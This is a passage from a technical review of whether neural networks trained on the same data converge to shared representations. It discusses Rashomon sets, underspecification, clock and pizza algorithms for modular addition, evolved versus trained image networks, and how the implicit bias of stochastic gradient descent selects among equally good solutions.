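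If the threshold is instead 0.04 above the best loss in each class, the large class allows only weights within 0.2 of (1, 1). The greatest distance between two acceptable models is then 0.4 in both classes, and no model that was acceptable in the small class is still acceptable in the large one. An acceptable model that uses only x₁ was at least 1.13 away from one that uses only x₂, whereas any two acceptable models in the large class are at most 0.4 apart. This is the convergence Huh and colleagues describe, and it happens because the larger class has a lower best loss.

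The choice of threshold matters only while larger classes still lower the best loss. Once F contains a model with the lowest possible loss, G cannot improve on it, so L\*(G) = L\*(F) and the moving threshold no longer changes. The Rashomon set then cannot shrink under either definition. A classifier that fits all its training labels has reached this point for its training loss, but nobody knows how far language models are from it. A shrinking set can therefore support the capacity hypothesis only while larger models still find better solutions. Beyond that point, defending the hypothesis requires a reason why training would prefer some of the remaining solutions.

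### The number of models and the spread of their predictions

A larger set of models does not necessarily contain more disagreement. Hsu and Calmon measure disagreement separately for each input, using the probabilities that every model in a fixed-threshold set assigns to the input's possible labels. They require any measure of disagreement to lie between 1 and the number of labels, c, and never to fall when predictions are added. Under these rules, a larger class cannot reduce disagreement at a fixed threshold.

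Their own measure, Rashomon capacity, equals 2^C, with

C = max over P of min over q of E[ KL(h(x) ‖ q) ].

The average is over models h drawn with probabilities P, and q is the single prediction closest to all of theirs. C is the largest number of bits, over all choices of P, that one label drawn from a model's prediction can reveal about which model made it. If all models give the same probabilities, C is 0 and the capacity is 1. If one model gives 100% to "cat" and another gives 100% to "dog", the capacity is 2. If they give 90% instead, it is 1.44.

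If a third model gives 50% to each label, the capacity stays at 1.44, because its prediction lies exactly between the other two. Hsu and Calmon prove that at most c models from the set are enough to give its full capacity, however many models it contains. Rashomon capacity describes the worst case within the set, so two models produced by training may agree more as the class grows, even though the set still contains models that disagree strongly.

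### The Rashomon ratio

The raw size of a Rashomon set is hard to compare across classes, so Semenova and colleagues also divide it by the size of the whole class:

Rashomon ratio = volume of R(F, θ) / volume of F.

For a finite class, volume can simply mean the number of models. The set of good models can grow while its ratio to the whole class falls. If a class of 100 models contains 10 good ones and a class of 10,000 contains 50, the set is five times larger, but the ratio drops from 10% to 0.5%.

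Semenova and colleagues measured the ratio for decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. They used 38 data sets, trees with one to seven levels of questions, and a margin of 5 percentage points above the lowest error at each depth. As the trees got deeper, the lowest error typically fell at first while the ratio rose or stayed about the same. After the error levelled off, the ratio dropped steeply. Every data set showed all or part of this pattern. As the class grows, the ratio goes to zero for some data but may not for others.

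Many good models can remain even when the ratio falls. For trees of depth seven, even the larger ratios in these experiments were only about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent. Semenova and colleagues also show how the set of good models could grow exponentially. If each step up in complexity adds at least C times as many good models as the step before, then after T steps the set contains at least (C^T − 1)/(C − 1) models. For C = 3 and T = 7, that is 1,093. They assume this rate of growth and do not prove that it holds for real data.

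If one counts different sets of predictions on the training examples instead of different models, the number of equally good ones eventually stops growing with the size of the class. Ten training examples with two possible labels have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelings, and 11 of these contain at most one error. A class large enough to produce every labeling therefore produces exactly 11 acceptable ones, or 1.1% of the total. Semenova and colleagues call this share the pattern Rashomon ratio and prove that it approaches a fixed value as the class grows. Once a class can produce every labeling, enlarging it adds no new ones, but the added models can still differ in their predictions for other inputs or in how they compute the same predictions.

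For infinite classes, which include all ordinary neural networks, the ratio also depends on how one assigns probabilities to the models. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, describe this choice as largely arbitrary. Suppose a classifier is a cut-off point on a line, and the good cut-offs fill an interval of length 1. If one draws cut-offs evenly from a surrounding interval of length 10, the ratio is 10%. Widening that surrounding interval to 20 lowers the ratio to 5%, even though the good cut-offs are the same.

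The ratio is more useful for measuring how easily random sampling would find a good model. It does not measure how similar two good models are, so a decline with size is not evidence of convergence. The formal definition of underspecification that Teney and colleagues use has the same problem. It takes a set of models that fit the data but disagree on inputs from outside the training distribution, and divides the volume of that set by the volume of the whole class. By this definition, underspecification can decrease with size even if the number of conflicting models increases.

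### A count for linear regression

In linear regression, we can calculate the dimension of the set of equally good solutions exactly. A model with p features predicts a weighted sum of them, so it has p weights. Fitting n examples perfectly means solving Xw = y, where X is the n × p table of features, w is the list of weights and y is the list of targets. If 10 examples give 10 independent equations, each equation removes one degree of freedom, so for p ≥ 10 the solutions with zero loss form a flat space of dimension p − 10. This space is a single point for p = 10, and it has 2 dimensions for p = 12 and 990 for p = 1,000.

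The smallest case has one example and two features. If x = (1, 1) and y = 2, every pair of weights that adds up to 2 has zero loss. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit the example, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 2 and 5. Gradient descent that starts from zero still returns just one solution, (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squared weights.

The count overstates underspecification because it is based only on training loss. D'Amour and colleagues also require equal performance on held-out data, and many of the solutions fail that test. For example, suppose the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the best weights are w\*. A model with weights w then has an extra held-out error of ‖w − w\*‖², so two models close to the best error must have nearly the same weights. With a thousand features, the weights can vary along 990 dimensions without changing the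 fit to the 10 training examples, but unlimited test data would rule out all of that variation.

If two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every example from the training distribution, no amount of data from that distribution, including held-out data, can determine how to divide the weight between them. D'Amour and colleagues found a real case in genetics, where neighboring variants are often strongly correlated. They built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different set of variants to represent the correlated clusters. The predictors performed about equally well on British test participants, but their performance varied much more on participants from other backgrounds. Performance on the two groups was only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

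D'Amour and colleagues analyse very wide networks in which the first layer has fixed random weights and only the second layer is trained. They let the number of units and the number of examples grow together in a fixed ratio. Two networks with independent random first layers end up with indistinguishable test error, yet the functions they compute are nearly as different as that error allows. A small shift of the inputs, chosen to raise one network's error, can triple it and leave the other's almost unchanged. So even at infinite width, networks that perform equally well can compute different functions. But because the amount of data also grows without limit, the analysis doesn't show that widening a network on a fixed data set increases disagreement.

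### Variation between runs at different sizes

Few of these results compare the variation between runs at different model sizes. D'Amour and colleagues come closest with Big Transfer (BiT), a scaled-up ResNet pretrained on a much larger collection of images. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains images of familiar objects in varied settings.

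| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The larger model's accuracy varied less between runs on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast, so the spread did not consistently rise or fall with size. The share of images on which two runs gave different labels fell from 16% to 6% on ImageNet and from 51% to 25% on ObjectNet. Some of this drop follows from higher accuracy, because two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong. That limits disagreement on ImageNet to about 48% for ResNet-50 and 28% for BiT. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of size, because all the BiT runs started from the same pretrained network while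 each ResNet-50 started from scratch.

Single runs are a poor basis for such comparisons. On a test of social stereotypes, the five BERT copies that differed only in their random seed scored up to 3.35 points apart. D'Amour and colleagues note that this is larger than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data.

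*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) accounted for this noise by using 10 pretraining seeds and fine-tuning each pretrained model 5 times. The larger BERT models still did worse than smaller ones on some examples. So a larger model can do better on average and still get examples wrong that a smaller one gets right.

More recent evidence from language models favors the other side. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which excludes agreement that comes from both being right. In the results from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, every pair agreed at a higher rate than the 0.127 expected by chance. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models with the same developer, the same base architecture or similar sizes.

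One would expect this if stronger models were converging, although the finding concerns accuracy rather than size. The questions that two strong models both miss may also be unusual. If many have one especially tempting wrong answer, or a mistake in the answer key, the models would agree more often without any change in how they work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap across developers, with an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but did not vary model size.

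### Predictions and representations

All of this evidence concerns predictions, and two networks can make different predictions from the same representation. Suppose two networks have identical hidden layers, in which one unit detects the shape of a bird and another detects a natural background, and every bird in the training images appears in nature. One network's last layer uses the shape unit and the other's uses the background unit. Their kernels match perfectly, but the networks give different answers for a bird on a city street. Such differences in the last layer could account for part of the spread that D'Amour and colleagues found on stress tests.

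Matching predictions don't imply matching representations either. The stretched linear networks have different kernels, yet no stress test could distinguish them. Counting different predictions can therefore miss differences between representations as well as suggest ones that don't exist.

Teney and colleagues trained three models to answer questions about photographs, and the models gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data. Maps of which objects in a photograph influenced each answer showed that the models relied on different visual cues. This suggests that models can agree on familiar data for different reasons, although the maps do not measure how much their kernels differ.

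## Networks that reach the same result by different internal means

In very small networks, researchers can inspect the whole computation instead of inferring it from predictions. They have done this most thoroughly for networks that do modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, and for networks that draw a single picture. In both cases, networks with nearly the same outputs appear to compute them differently.

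### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, a task with only 59² = 3,481 possible questions. They used 80% of the questions for training and kept only the networks that answered all the rest correctly.

Many of these networks place the numbers on a circle. For a modulus p, the number t sits at the angle 2πkt/p, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers sit like the hours on a clock face, 30° apart.

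The clock algorithm adds the two angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. In coordinates, this uses identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, so the network has to multiply a quantity from one input by one from the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the component that mixes information from different input positions using weights it computes from the input.

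The pizza algorithm averages the two positions instead, which gives a point inside the circle. For 10 + 3, this midpoint lies in the direction of 15°. For 5 + 8, it lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the angle of the answer. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region around each line forms two opposite slices of a pizza. To find the slice, the network needs absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It then approximately doubles the angle using |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

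The two algorithms therefore arrange the same questions differently:

| Question (modulo 12) | Answer | Clock: angle and distance from centre | Pizza: angle and distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 30°, 1 | 15°, 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 30°, 1 | 195°, 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 30°, 1 | 15°, 0.26 |
| 4 + 10 | 2 | 60°, 1 | at the centre |

The clock algorithm represents 10 + 3 at the same point as the other two questions whose answer is 1. In the pizza algorithm, the closest question in the table is 4 + 10, which has a different answer.

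Both algorithms end by giving each candidate answer c a score, or logit, and choosing the highest. With w = 2πk/p, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. This distance is zero for numbers on opposite sides, such as 4 and 10, so a network cannot add them using one circle alone. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

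### How the researchers told them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant, which makes it harder for the network to multiply. One of the two scores they used to classify the results, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly the logits respond to a small change in either input vector. It should be close to 1 for the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two vectors. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the standard one 0.33.

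Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among questions with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all questions. A low value means the difference largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

The researchers also removed all but one circle from each network. The constant-attention network then failed completely at certain differences, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% accuracy and the standard network reached 100%.

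For each isolated circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. The 75% is weaker evidence for the clock formula than it looks, because *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that a set of clock functions explains 81% of the variance of artificial pizza logits, and vice versa. A good fit to one formula therefore doesn't rule out the other. The gap between 99% and 75% is still informative, and the gradient test doesn't depend on how well the formulas fit.

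### The effect of width, depth and attention

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and constant attention. Their networks used αM + (1 − α)J, where M is the learned table of attention weights, J is a table of ones, and α is the attention rate. They trained one-layer networks with attention rates between 0 and 1 and widths from 32 to 512. The clock algorithm dominated above a certain attention rate and the pizza algorithm below it, and this threshold rose with width. They attribute this rise to width strengthening the linear layers more than the attention.

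At an intermediate attention rate, narrow networks tend to learn clocks and wide ones pizzas. Width changes which solution is common, but that doesn't mean it reduces the number of solutions. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks of width 1,024 with ordinary attention (α = 1) and, after several tries, obtained a pizza. Wide networks could therefore still learn the alternative to the clock, though a single example doesn't show how the overall variety of solutions changes with width.

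Many networks used neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on clean circles, compared with 10%, 12% and 6% of the networks with two, three and four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left these arrangements for future study. The two known solutions were rarer in deeper networks, but it isn't clear how much the remaining networks resembled one another.

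### Whether clocks and pizzas are different representations

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes that the two algorithms are fundamentally different and describes both as versions of one procedure. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on a circle of one frequency. Circles of different frequencies group the answers differently, and only the correct answer fits all of the groups. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can carry out this procedure, so their result does not show that the networks share a kernel.

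Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the representations match. They collected all first-layer neurons of one frequency and examined the values these neurons compute just before the ReLU step. A typical neuron computes

cos(2πfa/p + φ) + cos(2πfb/p + ψ),

where f is its frequency and φ and ψ are its phases, the shifts it applies to the two inputs. If every neuron uses the same phase for both inputs, the group depends only on the sum of the two position vectors. The questions then fill a two-dimensional disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the two positions stay separate, and the questions lie on a four-dimensional version of a doughnut's surface, called a torus.

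In both types of transformer, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the questions formed a disc. These transformers included the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of networks, the distribution of neuron phases was very similar in the two types, with a small but statistically significant difference. The shapes in later layers were also nearly identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

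This is strong evidence against the two transformers having different geometry in the first layer. Some solutions still differ, however. Networks that received the two number vectors side by side, rather than added together, learned a torus instead of a disc. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc but can't turn it back, because the disc doesn't distinguish 0 + 1 from 1 + 0. All of these networks had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the study doesn't show whether the agreement depends on width.

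A shared shape is also a weaker form of agreement than alignment. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare discs after relabelling the inputs to correct for frequency, whereas CKA and mKNN compare the same inputs in both networks. On a 12-hour circle with frequency 1, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 11, but with frequency 5 they are 5 and 7. The two circles have the same shape and are used in the same algorithm, but their CKA and their mKNN score with k = 2 are both 0.

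Alignment between two networks therefore depends on how many frequencies each one uses. Addition modulo 59 has 29 possible frequencies. Suppose each network uses a random set of m of them, all at equal strength. The CKA between their number embeddings (the vectors they assign to single numbers) is then the share of each network's frequencies that the other also uses, which is m/29 on average. This average is 0.17 when each network uses five frequencies and 1 when each uses all 29.

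Two papers give the capacity hypothesis some support. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that a network with 512 neurons uses all 11 frequencies for addition modulo 23, and that each neuron uses only one. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds that neurons spread evenly over the available frequencies in a more general version of the task. A network with fewer than 11 single-frequency neurons could not cover all 11 frequencies, so sufficient width could remove one source of disagreement between networks trained from different seeds. But neither result comes from comparing networks of different widths.

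The resulting agreement would also contain little information about numbers. When a network uses every frequency equally, all pairs of different numbers are equally far apart, so the shared kernel shows only whether two numbers are the same. McCracken and colleagues find that adding layers or trainable number embeddings instead sharply reduces the number of frequencies a network uses, so networks trained from different seeds can again use different ones.

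### Two networks that draw the same skull

The second case compares networks found by different kinds of search. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from sets of 15. A small neural network produced each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind the chosen pictures and gradually added new units and connections. The search was open-ended because visitors had no fixed target.

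In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took an evolved network from Picbreeder that draws a skull and rewrote it as a standard layered network without changing its computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures were effectively identical. Because the networks shared an architecture, the second could in principle have learned the evolved solution exactly.

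Because the networks' only inputs are pixel coordinates, each hidden unit's activity can be mapped across all pixels as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units showed irregular patches, and left-right symmetry appeared only at the output. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for images of a butterfly and an apple. Irregular patterns also appeared in networks that used only ReLU units.

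They also varied one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. Varying some weights in the evolved skull network opened the mouth or made an eye wink. In the apple network, varying one weight swung the stem from side to side. Varying weights in the trained skull network distorted the picture without any recognizable pattern.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as separate computations for the left and right halves of a symmetric skull. "Entangled" means that mechanisms for things that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the size of an apple also changes its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism per concept and keeps independent concepts separate. They hypothesize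 that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations.

Since a rotation can mix units without changing the kernel, the disorder could be an artefact of looking at individual units. Kumar and colleagues tested this by viewing the trained skull network along its principal components, which made it look slightly more orderly. They also changed weights in random directions, which does not favour any particular set of axes, and the contrast between the networks remained. A simple rotation is therefore an unlikely explanation, though they judged order by eye and reported no alignment score.

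The comparison is also between an evolved network and a trained one, whereas the capacity hypothesis is about trained networks. This comparison shows that a well-organized solution exists and that gradient descent found a different one, but not how much two skull networks trained by gradient descent would differ from each other. The difference between evolved and trained representations may still matter in practice. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses similar matched pairs to argue that the evolved kind better protects earlier skills when a network continues to learn.

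### What the skull implies for large models

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as an analogy for the full range of a large model's behavior. They rely on examples of inconsistent answers and on other researchers' findings, and don't examine the internals of a large model themselves. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese each time. Kumar and colleagues infer that it added different kinds of objects using different mechanisms. They also cite work that found collections of narrow rules, instead of one general method, in a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

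The GPT-3 example is weaker evidence of fracture than the skull example. The two skull networks produce the same outputs but differ internally, whereas GPT-3 made a visible mistake that could have several causes. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake. Kumar and colleagues say that the newer model may have merged its mechanisms for addition, or that more training examples may have covered the gaps while the fractures remained. Their examples don't show which explanation is correct, and the researchers present fracture in large models as a possibility that needs study.

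Large models could have fractured representations and still be aligned with each other. Two models that learn the same collection of narrow rules would have similar kernels, however poorly organized those rules are. The hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues casts doubt on whether scale produces good representations, but leaves open whether it produces shared ones.

### Whether small, narrow tasks are a fair test

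A defender of the capacity hypothesis can point out that these networks are small and that each has one narrow task. A network that draws one skull gains nothing from a general representation of faces. Huh and colleagues do not extend the platonic representation hypothesis to systems built for a single purpose, so neither case refutes it.

The cases still show which premise of the capacity argument can fail. Both have a solution with almost no error, and the networks are large enough to express it. The data are also unusually complete. The skull network trained on every pixel of a 256 × 256 image, and the addition networks answered every question in the held-out set correctly.

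The loss also leaves almost no room for the outputs to differ. One of the pizza networks without attention had a cross-entropy of about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Each question has one correct answer, so the entropy is zero and all of this is excess loss. By the earlier bound of √(2ε), the predictions of two networks with this loss can differ by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. Uniqueness is the premise that fails, because low loss doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses in one case, or whether the skull network is orderly or disorderly in the other.

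A larger class of networks would still contain both skull networks, so more capacity alone cannot make the solution unique. Size would have to make training reach the same one more consistently, and these cases give little evidence of that. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent on Picbreeder images finds solutions built from reusable parts only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. If so, making a network deeper can move it into or out of that range.

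Changing the loss had a clearer effect. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the first network's hidden activity and penalized the first when its activity was hard to compress. The penalty barely changed how the butterfly looked, but it made the hidden patterns follow the butterfly's symmetry more closely. In a typical run, it also reduced the training steps a transformer needed to generalize on division modulo 97 by a factor of about 12. These results concern the regularity of each network, and the hidden patterns were again compared by eye.

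Training on more tasks might also help, as the multitask argument predicts. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, until representing their symmetry once becomes easier than learning each half separately. They think this could unify the representation, but might also lower the loss and add more fractures. If it did unify the representation in a network of fixed size, the added tasks would explain the convergence. Defending the broader hypothesis by pointing to narrow tasks therefore relies on task diversity and gives the capacity hypothesis no separate support.

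## The case that training decides which solution is reached

If added capacity does not make the solution unique, something else must determine which solution a network reaches, and a third view of shared representations holds that it is the training procedure. On this view, larger networks have more low-loss solutions, but training reaches only a small and unrepresentative subset of them. Two networks share a representation if their training runs lead to the same subset, however many other solutions exist.

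An implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to reach some low-loss solutions rather than others, even though the loss does not favor them. The capacity hypothesis can still be true as the solution set grows if an implicit bias leads every run to the same solution. However, the bias supports the hypothesis only if it is stronger in larger networks.

### The simplicity bias hypothesis

Huh and colleagues also rely on an implicit bias. They accept that a larger model can fit the same data in more ways, which on its own would make two large models less likely to agree. They counter this with their simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that networks are biased toward simple fits and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". Part of the bias can come from deliberate measures, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and dropout, which switches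 off random units during training. But Huh and colleagues expect networks to favour simple solutions even without them.

The argument needs the bias toward simple solutions to strengthen as networks grow, because the growing number of alternatives can outweigh a bias of fixed strength. Suppose there is one simplest solution and N more complicated ones, and training reaches each of the complicated ones with r times the probability of the simplest. A run then ends at the simplest solution with probability 1/(1 + rN). For r = 0.01 and N = 10, this is 91%, and two runs both end there 83% of the time. If a larger network has 1,000 alternatives and r stays the same, the probability drops to 9%, and two runs both end there less than 1% of the time. Keeping the agreement at 83% would require r to fall to 0.0001. A bias of fixed strength is enough only if training always reaches the simplest solution.

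A bias toward simple input-output functions cannot favor the plain linear network over the stretched one in the earlier example, because both compute the same function. To make their kernels agree, a bias has to act on the weights or the representation.

### How noisy training can select one representation

Ziyin and Chuang found a bias of this kind in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their embedded deep linear network is a stack of D trainable weight matrices between two fixed ones:

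f(x) = M_O W_D ⋯ W_1 M_I x.

The fixed matrices M_I and M_O can be any invertible matrices and represent the rest of a larger network. The targets are a linear function of the input plus random noise, y = Vx + ε. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. They may also receive different invertible transformations of the same inputs, which is a simple model of one network receiving photographs and another receiving their captions.

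Almost all of the lowest-loss solutions in this model are unaligned, so one picked at random will almost certainly not match another network's. As described earlier, multiplying one layer's weights by an invertible matrix T leaves the loss unchanged if the next layer's weights are multiplied by T's inverse. With two hidden units, T has four free entries, while the combinations of rotation and uniform scaling that CKA ignores have only two free parameters.

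Stochastic gradient descent does not pick at random. Ordinary gradient descent stops at a minimum, where the average gradient over all examples is zero. On small batches with noisy targets the gradient is not zero even there, so the stochastic version keeps moving the weights among solutions with the same loss. Ziyin and Chuang use an approximation from earlier work, in which the effect of this movement is the same as adding a penalty to the loss:

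average of ℓ + η · average of ‖∇ℓ‖².

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to all the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. When η is very small, the first term limits the solutions to networks with the lowest possible loss, and the second term determines which of them is reached.

The diagonal network shows how the choice works. Let the inputs be uncorrelated with variance 1, and add noise of variance σ² to each of the two targets. The loss is then 2σ² for all values of a and b, so the loss itself still expresses no preference. For one example with hidden vector h, the squared gradient is 4‖ε‖²‖h‖² for the second layer and 4‖W2ᵀε‖²‖x‖² for the first. Averaging over inputs and noise gives

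penalty = 8σ²(a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b²).

The penalty is 32σ² at a = b = 1 and about 816σ² at a = 10, b = 1. Stretching a direction makes the second layer's gradients larger and the first layer's smaller. The two effects balance only at a = 1, where a² + 1/a² is smallest.

The same holds for networks that are not diagonal, with any number of hidden units from two upward. Write ‖W‖² for the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The penalty becomes 8σ²(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²), and since W2W1 must be the identity matrix I,

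‖W1 − W2ᵀ‖² = ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖² − 4.

The left side cannot be negative, so the penalty is at least 32σ², and it reaches this value only when W2 = W1ᵀ. Then W1ᵀW1 = I, and the hidden layer's kernel is XᵀX, the kernel of the inputs. The solutions that reach this minimum differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves the kernel unchanged. A network with two hidden units and one with a thousand therefore end up with the same kernel. The idle third unit in the earlier example would raise the penalty from 32σ² to 832σ², so training would remove its effect too.

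Rescaling an input coordinate does not change the result either. If a second network receives the first coordinate multiplied by ten, its penalty is smallest when its first layer undoes the multiplication. The hidden layer is then a rotated copy of the original inputs, enlarged about 2.7 times in every direction, and neither the rotation nor the enlargement affects CKA.

Ziyin and Chuang prove the general version for networks of any depth. If two networks minimize the penalized loss, every layer of one is perfectly aligned with every layer of the other. The theorem's only capacity requirement is that the width be at least the rank of V, the number of independent directions the task uses. In the example, one hidden unit would not be enough because it can pass on only one direction, and two networks this narrow might pass on different ones. Two units remove this source of disagreement, and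 adding more has no effect.

Ziyin and Chuang conclude that none of the three causes proposed by Huh and colleagues explains alignment in their model. There is only one task, and all the solutions compute the same function, so they have equal capacity and are equally simple in that sense. The penalty favours small activations and small gradients, so one could still call it a simplicity bias, but its strength depends on the learning rate and the noise, and the theorem does not imply that it grows with model size.

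### What breaks the alignment

The result depends on the details of training. For several of the changes that Ziyin and Chuang discuss, and for the removal of the noise, one can work out the hidden layer in the two-input example:

| Change | Hidden layer in the example |
|---|---|
| None | Rotated copy of the inputs, up to scale |
| Weight decay in place of the gradient penalty; first input × 10 | First direction stretched 3.2 times |
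| Gradient flow in place of stochastic gradient descent | Depends on the starting weights |
| First target × 10 | First direction stretched 10 times |
| No noise in the targets | Any stretch is equally good |
| Training stuck at a saddle point | One direction missing |

Weight decay minimizes the sum of squared weights. When the inputs are untransformed, it favours the same solution as the gradient penalty. When one network's first input is multiplied by ten, weight decay splits the correction equally between the two layers, which leaves a stretch of √10 in the hidden layer. That stretch is enough to change the nearest neighbour of O from P to Q in the earlier example. This exception matters in practice because most large networks use weight decay.

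Gradient flow is an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no batch noise. It conserves the difference W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ throughout training. For a single coordinate whose two weights must multiply to 1, weights that start at 1.94 and 0 end at 2 and 0.5, while weights that start at 0 and 1.94 end at 0.5 and 2. The final representation therefore depends on the starting weights.

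The theorem treats inputs and targets differently. Recording the first target in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies it by ten, and the penalty then favours a hidden layer with the same tenfold stretch. Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has tested this prediction. If it holds in practice, two networks that see the same inputs but learn differently scaled outputs will have different kernels, even though each network's outputs can be converted exactly into the other's.

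Alignment also fails if each network's data contain information that the targets depend on and the other network's data lack. A saddle point, where the loss is flat but not minimal, can hold a network at a solution that uses only some of the required directions. Finally, for some inputs the aligned solution lies in a very steep valley of the loss. Training steps of ordinary size would overshoot it, so stochastic gradient descent settles at a less steep point before reaching it.

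The row without noise follows from the formula. The penalty is proportional to σ², so when σ = 0, every solution has a penalty of zero and the bias disappears. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, such as those that learned modular addition, come close to this condition. The noise must also be independent of the input. Ziyin and Chuang state that their result fails when the target is a general nonlinear function of the input, because the network's errors then depend on the input.

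The proof also compares only the minimizers of the penalized loss and doesn't show that stochastic gradient descent reaches them. Ziyin and Chuang report perfect alignment in experiments on deep linear networks. In the aligned solution, however, the intermediate layers only rotate their inputs and do little meaningful computation, which is why every layer can match every other. An image classifier builds up its features over many nonlinear layers, and its early layers don't match its late ones. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how much of the agreement between real networks comes from the training procedure.

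### Models of different size at the same loss

If training selects among equally good solutions, its effect should be visible in networks that have reached the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this for language models in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. The minimum possible loss on real text is unknown, so they generated artificial text from three sources whose probabilities they could compute: a random grammar, a simpler model in which hidden states emit words, and OPT, an existing language model restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. They then trained transformers with between 2 million and 730 million parameters to fill in missing words until the loss was close to the minimum.

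The representations were compared using linear probes. These are linear classifiers trained on a network's frozen representations, here to recover information such as the hidden grammatical symbols behind a sentence. Among networks with almost the same loss, probes performed better on the larger ones, with gains of 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three kinds of text.

Networks of a single size could also differ. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer with 235 million parameters in the ordinary way, and trained another with an added objective designed to make its representation less useful while keeping the loss low. They also evaluated a "look-up table", a hypothetical model whose representation of a sentence is simply the list of correct probabilities. Its loss is perfect by construction. On the text from the random grammar, where the lowest possible loss is 3.196, they obtained:

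| Model | Loss | Probe accuracy, task A (%) | Probe accuracy, task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

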